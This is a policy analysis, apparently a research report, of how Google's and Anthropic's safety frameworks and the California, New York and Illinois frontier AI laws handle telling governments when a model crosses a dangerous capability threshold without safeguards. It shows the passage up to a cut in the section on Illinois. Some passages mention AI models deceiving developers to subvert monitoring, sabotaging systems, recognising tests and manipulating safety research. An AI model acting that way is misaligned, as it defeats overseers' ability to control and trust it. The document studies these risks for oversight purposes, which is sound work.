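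In September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first and restricted who could use it (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company set out its approach to the model's safety on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The main findings on AI research in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) are that Argon has not significantly accelerated the process from end to end and that it is automating some components while people remain involved. Both suggest that Argon falls short of the CCL in the example above. Google also had outsiders test the model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Such tests are not notices under section 5.2, even if a government body takes part.

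There is no known public record of Google sending a government information under section 5.2. This is weak evidence about what has happened in private, because Google does not promise to publish its notices and would be unlikely to publish one about poorly protected weights. The simplest explanation is that Google has never made the assessment that would call for a notice.

An earlier episode suggests how the company treats loose promises. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the safety report that usually accompanies a release. About two weeks later it still had not published one, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke public commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. A late model card matters much less than an unprotected model, but anyone could see that the card was missing. Nobody outside Google would know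 that a notice to a government was overdue.

### The case for flexible wording

Google has a serious reason for not committing to fixed security levels. In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind described security as a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions lose much of their social value if others do not take them too. If three companies have equivalent models and two guard them poorly, a thief will target one of those two, so SL4 at the third would cost a great deal and protect the public very little. Google therefore recommends SL4 for automated AI research in its framework, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

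Flexibility about the notice itself has other advantages. The right recipient depends on the danger, since a nuclear weapons agency and a cyber agency have different expertise. A document explaining that a dangerous model's weights are badly guarded would be useful to a spy, so Google has good reason to be careful about what it writes down and who receives it. Methods for measuring these risks are also still new, and a company that had to report every doubtful test result might overwhelm officials with notices that meant little, or choose tests less likely to produce doubtful results.

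The GovAI staff member who reviewed version 3.1 considers it an improvement overall, and welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels and the stronger security standard for misuse. The reviewer's main complaint is that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google may involve external parties "as needed", but it does not specify when, what role they would play or what information they would receive. The reviewer contrasts this with Anthropic, which has committed to seek external review of its risk assessments under certain conditions.

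The arguments for flexibility support leaving open what a notice contains and who receives it, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving open whether Google sends one. A company can protect secrets by briefing a few cleared officials in person, and it can avoid sending them too many reports by covering only models that have reached a CCL. The collective-action argument is even a reason to tell a government. If every developer's security falls short because none will pay for more than its rivals do, a government is better placed than any single company to change what they all do. Under section 1.3.5, however, a shortfall shared by all developers is a ground for Google to accept the risk, and therefore not to tell officials about it.

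## Anthropic's promise to notify the US government and what replaced it

Anthropic promised more firmly than Google to tell a government about a dangerous model, but dropped the promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Since then it has relied mainly on public reports. Anthropic upgraded its safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025, while the promise was in force. In November 2026, under the new arrangement, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

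### Consultation in 2023, notice by 2025

The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, provided for consulting governments in an extreme emergency. Anthropic had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It said it could imagine loosening those limits substantially if, for instance, a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. The decision would still have been Anthropic's, and the company did not have to consult governments when a model crossed a threshold in ordinary circumstances.

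In Section 7.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic made a much more general promise to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, the baseline standard for all its models at the time. ASL-2 consisted of fairly ordinary measures, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and keeping out most opportunistic attackers. The change log lists no such addition in 2025, so the clause probably dates from version 2.0 (October 2024).

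Anthropic wrote that it "will" notify the government, whereas Google only "aims" to share information. Anthropic also had to give notice whenever a model crossed the capability threshold, without first deciding that the risk was unmitigated or that telling officials would improve safety. Suppose it had trained a model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. It would have had to notify the government whether its ASL-3 safeguards had been running for months or did not exist yet. In both cases, a letter stating only that the model needed ASL-3 would have kept the promise, so officials could not have told from the letter whether anything was wrong. Anthropic's plan for coping without the safeguards went to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no clause required the company to send that plan to an agency.

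The promise also covered doubtful cases, because Anthropic treated a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it expected it might spend a substantial period unable to rule out that its models had passed a threshold, even though they were not demonstrably close to it. Officials would therefore have heard about a possible danger before anyone had proved it, which is probably when a warning is most useful.

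In this clause, Anthropic set no deadline, named no agency, and did not promise to publish the notice or confirm that it had sent one. The notices would also have become less informative once every leading model needed ASL-3, because every one of them would then have required a notice. There was no separate trigger for ASL-4, the level Anthropic expected to need for models that could substantially improve a state's weapons programme.

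Anthropic published summaries of its test results when it released a model. Footnote 18 covered models that it kept training instead of releasing, or gave only a limited release. For these, it expected that it would "likely instead share evaluation details" with a US government entity. The wording is tentative, but officials would have learned much more from test results than from a bare notice, and the results would have covered the models that outsiders know least about. Anthropic also planned to share its lists of worrying weapons capabilities, which it kept secret, with organisations such as AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models.

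Under footnote 17, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a careless rival went ahead. The emergency exception of 2023 was similar, but under it Anthropic would have consulted the authorities before loosening its restrictions. By 2025 it would decide by itself and approach the government only to press for regulation. A change to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect, so officials could have learned of the lower standard when the public did.

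### What stands in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December, contains no promise to notify a government when a model crosses a threshold. The change log does not mention the removal. Its entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 list other edits, so Anthropic almost certainly removed the promise in version 3.0, which the log describes only as a comprehensive rewrite.

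The closest remaining promise concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. If models can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. Anthropic would not have to tell officials that one of its own models had made such a weapon possible.

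| Situation | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a threshold | Notify a US government entity, with no deadline | Discuss the crossing in a public Risk Report |
| The model stays inside the company | "Likely" share evaluation details with a US government entity | Publish an analysis within 30 days if its misalignment or AI-research risks are significantly greater than before |
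| Safeguards fall short | Restrict the model; share plans for interim measures with the board and the Trust | Discuss in the Risk Report whether Anthropic meets the standards it recommends |
| Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals have | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Describe its advocacy in the Risk Report; obtain approval from the board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role |

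Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, the report describes the test results, the safeguards in force and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It also discusses whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds in its policy and, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends at those thresholds. An official should learn more from a good Risk Report than from the old notice, including about missing safeguards. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the limits of Anthropic's analysis, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

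However, the reports must cover an unreleased model only if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models from high-stakes misalignment or automated research. High-stakes misalignment means that a model with access to sensitive systems sabotages them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The requirement does not extend to biological weapons risk. If an internal model could design a new pathogen but was no better than its predecessors at AI research or sabotage, Anthropic would not have to report on it until release, even though someone could steal it sooner. Under footnote 18 of the old policy, the US government would probably have received the test results.

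Another weakness is delay. Each report covers the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so the public might wait about seven months to read about a change that happened just after the first coverage date. For the most serious cases, Anthropic promises separate analyses sooner, either when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater misalignment or research risks.

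Anthropic may also remove material from the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous information from people who would exploit it, but it must disclose each redaction. The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees see the full report, but no government agency has a right to it.

External reviewers see nearly everything in a report. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for an outside researcher to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases, and it approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A government testing body could serve as a reviewer under these rules, but Anthropic does not have to invite one.

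Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations call for a developer at each threshold to make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the company's own arguments.

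They lose that power if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report explicitly. If Anthropic also concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, it must compare itself with its competitors in the report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its contacts with policymakers. Officials may well hear from Anthropic under this rule, but Anthropic would be making a case for regulation and would not have to tell them that its own safeguards are incomplete.

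Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a model over the research threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match them, delaying its own work if necessary. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors have built and how they protect it. A government with access to several companies could supply some of that evidence, but the policy does not provide for asking a government for it.

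Anthropic handles compliance with laws such as California's SB 53 in frameworks outside the policy, so dropping the voluntary promise did not end every duty to report to a government.

### The reasons for the change, and the objections

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective-action argument for the rewrite, similar to Google's case for flexible security levels. Anthropic adds that a developer that paused while others continued would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The company concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

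This is a serious argument against promising to build very expensive security alone, but it does not explain why Anthropic needed to drop the notice clause. A confidential letter to an agency would not slow Anthropic's research or help its competitors. Anthropic may have dropped the clause because its trigger was out of date. The trigger referred to ASL-2, and in version 3.0 Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards as numbered levels with fixed lists of controls, which it had found too rigid. By then its strongest models needed more than ASL-2 anyway. Anthropic may also have thought that a detailed public report made a private notice redundant. But it could have kept the promise by tying it to the new thresholds.

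Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to increase transparency and accountability, and GovAI partly agreed. In its assessment of version 3.0, GovAI values the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, because they reveal more about what the company is doing. It also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. But it cautions that both documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting anything comparable. In GovAI's view, whether the update does good overall depends on how Anthropic implements it and how its competitors react.

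The first Risk Report, from February 2026, gives some support to the worry about self-reporting. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

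METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. So the review process worked, and Anthropic was expected to revise the report. But an official who read only the original would have seen a correct conclusion that was poorly supported.

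The reviewers' independence has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review of the August report or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They describe the work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal Risk Report, and they expected the terms to differ in future.

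Critics can also point to a September report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). That case involved testing by a British body, whereas the old promise was to notify the US government. It still shows that a developer can withhold a model from a public body when cooperation is voluntary, even if the developer has long argued for outside scrutiny.

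### The weapons safeguards of May 2025

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the notice clause in version 2.2 was in force. The clause applied because a model that needs ASL-3 needs more than ASL-2. It applied whether or not Anthropic was sure that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, and even though the safeguards were ready.

It is unclear whether Anthropic sent the notice. The company did not mention one in that month's entry in its dated log of policy changes, but it had promised to tell an agency, not the public. Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had kept its promise, a weakness Google's clause shared.

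The log entry shows why a short notice might have misled its reader. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded every insider a state had compromised and sophisticated insiders in general, meaning staff who had or could request access to the systems that process model weights.

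Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. That argument is reasonable for this threshold, but an official who learned only that "ASL-3" was in place might have thought this meant the earlier, stricter standard.

If Anthropic did send a notice, it probably made little difference, because the company had the safeguards it required and the official would have had nothing urgent to decide. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the clause would have worked for a model without those safeguards.

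In the following months Anthropic began publishing reports on doubtful cases and having outsiders check them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

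Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for stronger models. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 made public reports with some outside review standard.

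### The research threshold of November 2026

Anthropic can meet the threshold that it announced in November in either of two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and this was the one it relied on. It has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
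- The rate is also double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would therefore bring a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9). This is a much more demanding test than doubling the researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

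Anthropic has changed the definition several times. In version 2.2, it referred to a year's growth in the effective computing power behind the world's most capable model. Anthropic put the average growth from 2018 to 2024 at about 35 times a year, so two years' growth would be roughly 1,000 times. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress from that period into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, and version 3.4 excluded cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if progress had fallen to half its old pace without AI and AI restored it, AI would have doubled the rate, but the threshold would not be met because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic acknowledges that a measurable threshold has been hard to define.

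Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July, and the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

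"Less than two" was therefore accurate, but an official who read it could not have known how close the figure was to two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's wider study of Anthropic, published in November. The study estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

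Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's internal models rule out the argument that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but that one could still make that argument from the public models alone. A government that monitored only released products could therefore have missed the acceleration.

METR interviewed Anthropic staff and saw an unusual amount of internal data, including training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and a forecast for a future model. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also said that much of that material could be interpreted in more than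 one way.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason not to publish the details, since a guide to faster AI research would increase the risk that the threshold addresses. But a confidential notice to a few cleared officials could have included them. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of having the study at all, endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would compel the company to give legislators information that it no longer offers under its policy.

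#### Which safeguards the threshold calls for

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings. Whether this was an unresolved crossing depends on which safeguards one treats as required. For a developer at this level, the industry recommendations call for a strong argument on each of these points:

- No user or thief, even with the backing of a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about SL4.
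- Malicious employees cannot do so either, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers.
- The models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic warns that the last argument needs especially high standards of evidence, because by then AI systems may be doing much of the safety research and could manipulate the results.

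Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. It includes ambitious research projects on security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, external review of its Risk Reports, and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic had launched the research projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also completed another part of the plan on 6 October, nearly three months early. This was an automated method of finding jailbreaks, which Anthropic compared with its programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The comparison covered only safeguards against biological weapons, so it is evidence of progress on misuse but has little bearing on theft or sabotage.

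Anthropic's crossing of the threshold was probably unresolved by the industry standard, because Thiergart estimated that SL4 security was still a distant goal for most laboratories. It is hard to identify any missing safeguard under the company's own plan, since Anthropic does not promise to finish the plan before it meets the threshold. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop thieves working for a state, at the equivalent threshold. Anthropic never fully defined that standard, but an outsider could at least have asked whether it was in place.

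#### What officials could learn from the announcement

Anthropic made the announcement in an amended prospectus for investors, which it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The company therefore technically informed a US government body, but the SEC reviews prospectuses to protect investors and has no particular expertise in AI safety. Anthropic probably would not have called it a "relevant" entity under the old clause. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

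The filing also did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. In an earlier draft from October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in a November draft it added that this had already happened. An agency that relied on Anthropic to recognise each crossing might therefore learn of some of them late, even if Anthropic had firmly promised to notify it.

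It is not publicly known whether Anthropic separately briefed a safety agency, or whether any government responded to the determination. The visible response was the company's own pause on releasing new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November. Amodei also described Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. Embedded evaluators may notice trouble before any official would, but they have no power to stop a training run.

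Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027. Version 3.4 requires the report to discuss whether the company has crossed the research threshold and whether it meets the recommended standards. It is less clear whether external review will be mandatory, because that rule covers reports on a model that Anthropic has judged to be over the threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that its overall rate of progress had crossed the threshold, but it did not make that judgement about any model it had built.

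## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to send reports to a state agency. A developer cannot escape these duties by rewriting its own policy, as Anthropic could with its promise to notify the US government. But most of these reports cover events, such as a death or a model deceiving its developer. An unresolved crossing is a situation in which a dangerous model lacks its safeguards, and perhaps nothing has happened yet.

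### Whom SB 53 covers, and which dangers

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

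Most of the duties fall only on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause names only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that failed to report.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

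- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

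Because the definition includes storage, badly guarded weights can pose a catastrophic risk even if nobody is using the model. Anthropic and Google both have thresholds for automated AI research, but under SB 53 a model that doubles the pace of AI progress poses a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to one of the three listed outcomes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, lists fully automated AI research among the problems that California has yet to address.

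### Incidents and crossings

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

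A frontier developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of Cal OES. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was being used internally.

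Suppose a developer finds that its newest model can plan and carry out attacks on power grids, and that the developer cannot adequately protect the model's weights. Nobody has stolen the weights, nobody has been hurt, and the model has not deceived anyone. None of the four definitions applies, so the developer owes no incident report. The 24-hour rule does not require a report either, however alarming the test results, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident.

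If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and kept them for later use, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt or a catastrophic risk materialised. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that amendments had narrowed certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. The theft of weights is probably one of these categories.

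Deception is the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm, and it can occur at the same time as a model crosses a threshold. If a model disables its monitoring by deceiving the engineers who run it, the episode may show both that the model has crossed a threshold for loss of control and that the existing safeguards do not work. But the exclusion applies if the developer learns of this ability from a test designed to reveal it, which is how frameworks are supposed to work. A developer may therefore have to report the problem only if testing misses it and it appears later.

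The California Legislature had a broader purpose. It found that timely incident reports would enable the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, which is close to a description of a crossing. But the operative sections define incidents by what has happened, not by what a model has become able to do.

It is easier to establish whether someone died than whether a model is over a threshold, particularly when each company writes its own thresholds. This is one reason to require reports of events rather than threshold crossings. Another is that a duty to report crossings would most burden the companies with the strictest frameworks, and might encourage others to set their thresholds higher or describe them more vaguely. But SB 53 already creates some of that incentive, because it penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks.

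### How news of a crossing could reach California

The most likely channel is a confidential summary. A large developer that assesses the catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its frontier models must send Cal OES a summary of the assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies to Cal OES in writing. Officials could learn most of what they would want to know from an honest summary written after a crossing.

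However, the law does not specify what the summary must contain. The developer does not have to name the threshold, identify the missing safeguard, describe how well it protects the model's weights or disclose whether training is continuing. It might summarize a long and worrying assessment in a few general sentences.

The words "internal use" also narrow the duty. The definition of catastrophic risk covers development and storage, but the summaries cover only risk that results from use inside the company. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the main dangers are that a criminal gets access to it or that a thief takes the weights. A developer could argue that neither results from its own staff using the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar gap for unreleased models.

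Officials may also have difficulty using what they receive. Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It must review incident reports from developers, but the law does not expressly require it to review the summaries. The law allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but does not list the summaries among the documents they may share. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amendment removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries.

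#### The published framework

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies mitigations, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages risk from internal use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads this as requiring a company to explain, before using a model extensively in-house, which mitigations it has and why it believes they are adequate. But the statutory wording only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" such reviews, which it can do in general terms without mentioning any particular model.

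The duty to comply has more force. A company breaks the law if its framework rules out internal use of a model until certain safeguards exist and it uses the model anyway, even if nobody has been hurt. But SB 53 does not require companies to report their own violations, so an unresolved crossing can be illegal without being reportable.

If a company's SB 53 framework said the company "will" notify a government of every crossing, as Anthropic's old policy did, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. A violation would be harder to prove if the company only "aims" to share information, in Google's phrase, and harder still if the framework lets the company accept the risk on its own judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for legal compliance, so a promise in one of their older policies is not necessarily enforceable under SB 53.

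If a company materially lowers its requirements because it cannot meet them, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Readers would learn that the standard had fallen, but not necessarily that the company had just built a model that failed to meet the old one.

Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report could publicly reveal that a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer does not have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company, or for sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it or help develop it.

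The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company would violate this rule if it told Cal OES its safeguards were adequate while knowing they did not exist. It is less clear whether the company could leave the subject out, because an omission can make a summary misleading.

#### Employees, penalties and the annual report

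An employee may be able to report a crossing when the company has no duty to. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even if no incident has occurred, they may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief directors and officers quarterly.

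If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An amendment removed contractors from this whistleblower protection, and a researcher who trains models but has no role in managing these risks may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't include Cal OES among those an employee may tell, although the Attorney General may pass a report on to other state agencies.

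A large developer that fails to report an incident, sends a deficient document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

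From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar one on whistleblower reports. An employee's warning about a crossing might appear in the Attorney General's figures, without the company's name. Neither report covers the internal-use summaries.

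### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that all three laws use the same core template. The New York and Illinois laws copy California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, so a crossing alone is not an incident in either state.

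| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
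| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Express power to pass summaries to other agencies | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
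| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual report by officials | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

#### New York

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot gain time by postponing its formal finding. New York applies this rule only to incidents. Extending it to crossings would matter a great deal, because Google's promise to inform authorities depends entirely on Google formally finding that a crossing has occurred.

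New York's officials can do more with the internal-use summaries. The office may share them with other governmental bodies at its discretion, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General where appropriate. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. Narayan reasons that some of the most serious risks may arise before release, since laboratories often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. If New York adopted the proposal, one informative summary could reach officials in several states.

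The office may also make rules to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting requirements if these would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to close the gap between incidents and crossings by requiring developers to report an unresolved crossing within 72 hours. Such a rule seems to fit the Act's wording, though a developer might challenge it as going beyond the Act. California's law gives Cal OES no comparable power. The agency's express rulemaking power concerns federal standards that could replace the state's own.

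New York's law is weaker on other points. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final Act omits the whistleblower protections and third-party audits of earlier drafts. The Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company could train a model in Texas, let only its staff in California use it, and owe New York no report. The Act would apply once customers in New York could use the model, but that would be too late for an early warning.

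The confidentiality clause may contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption to these reports, as the legislature evidently intended.

#### Illinois and its audits

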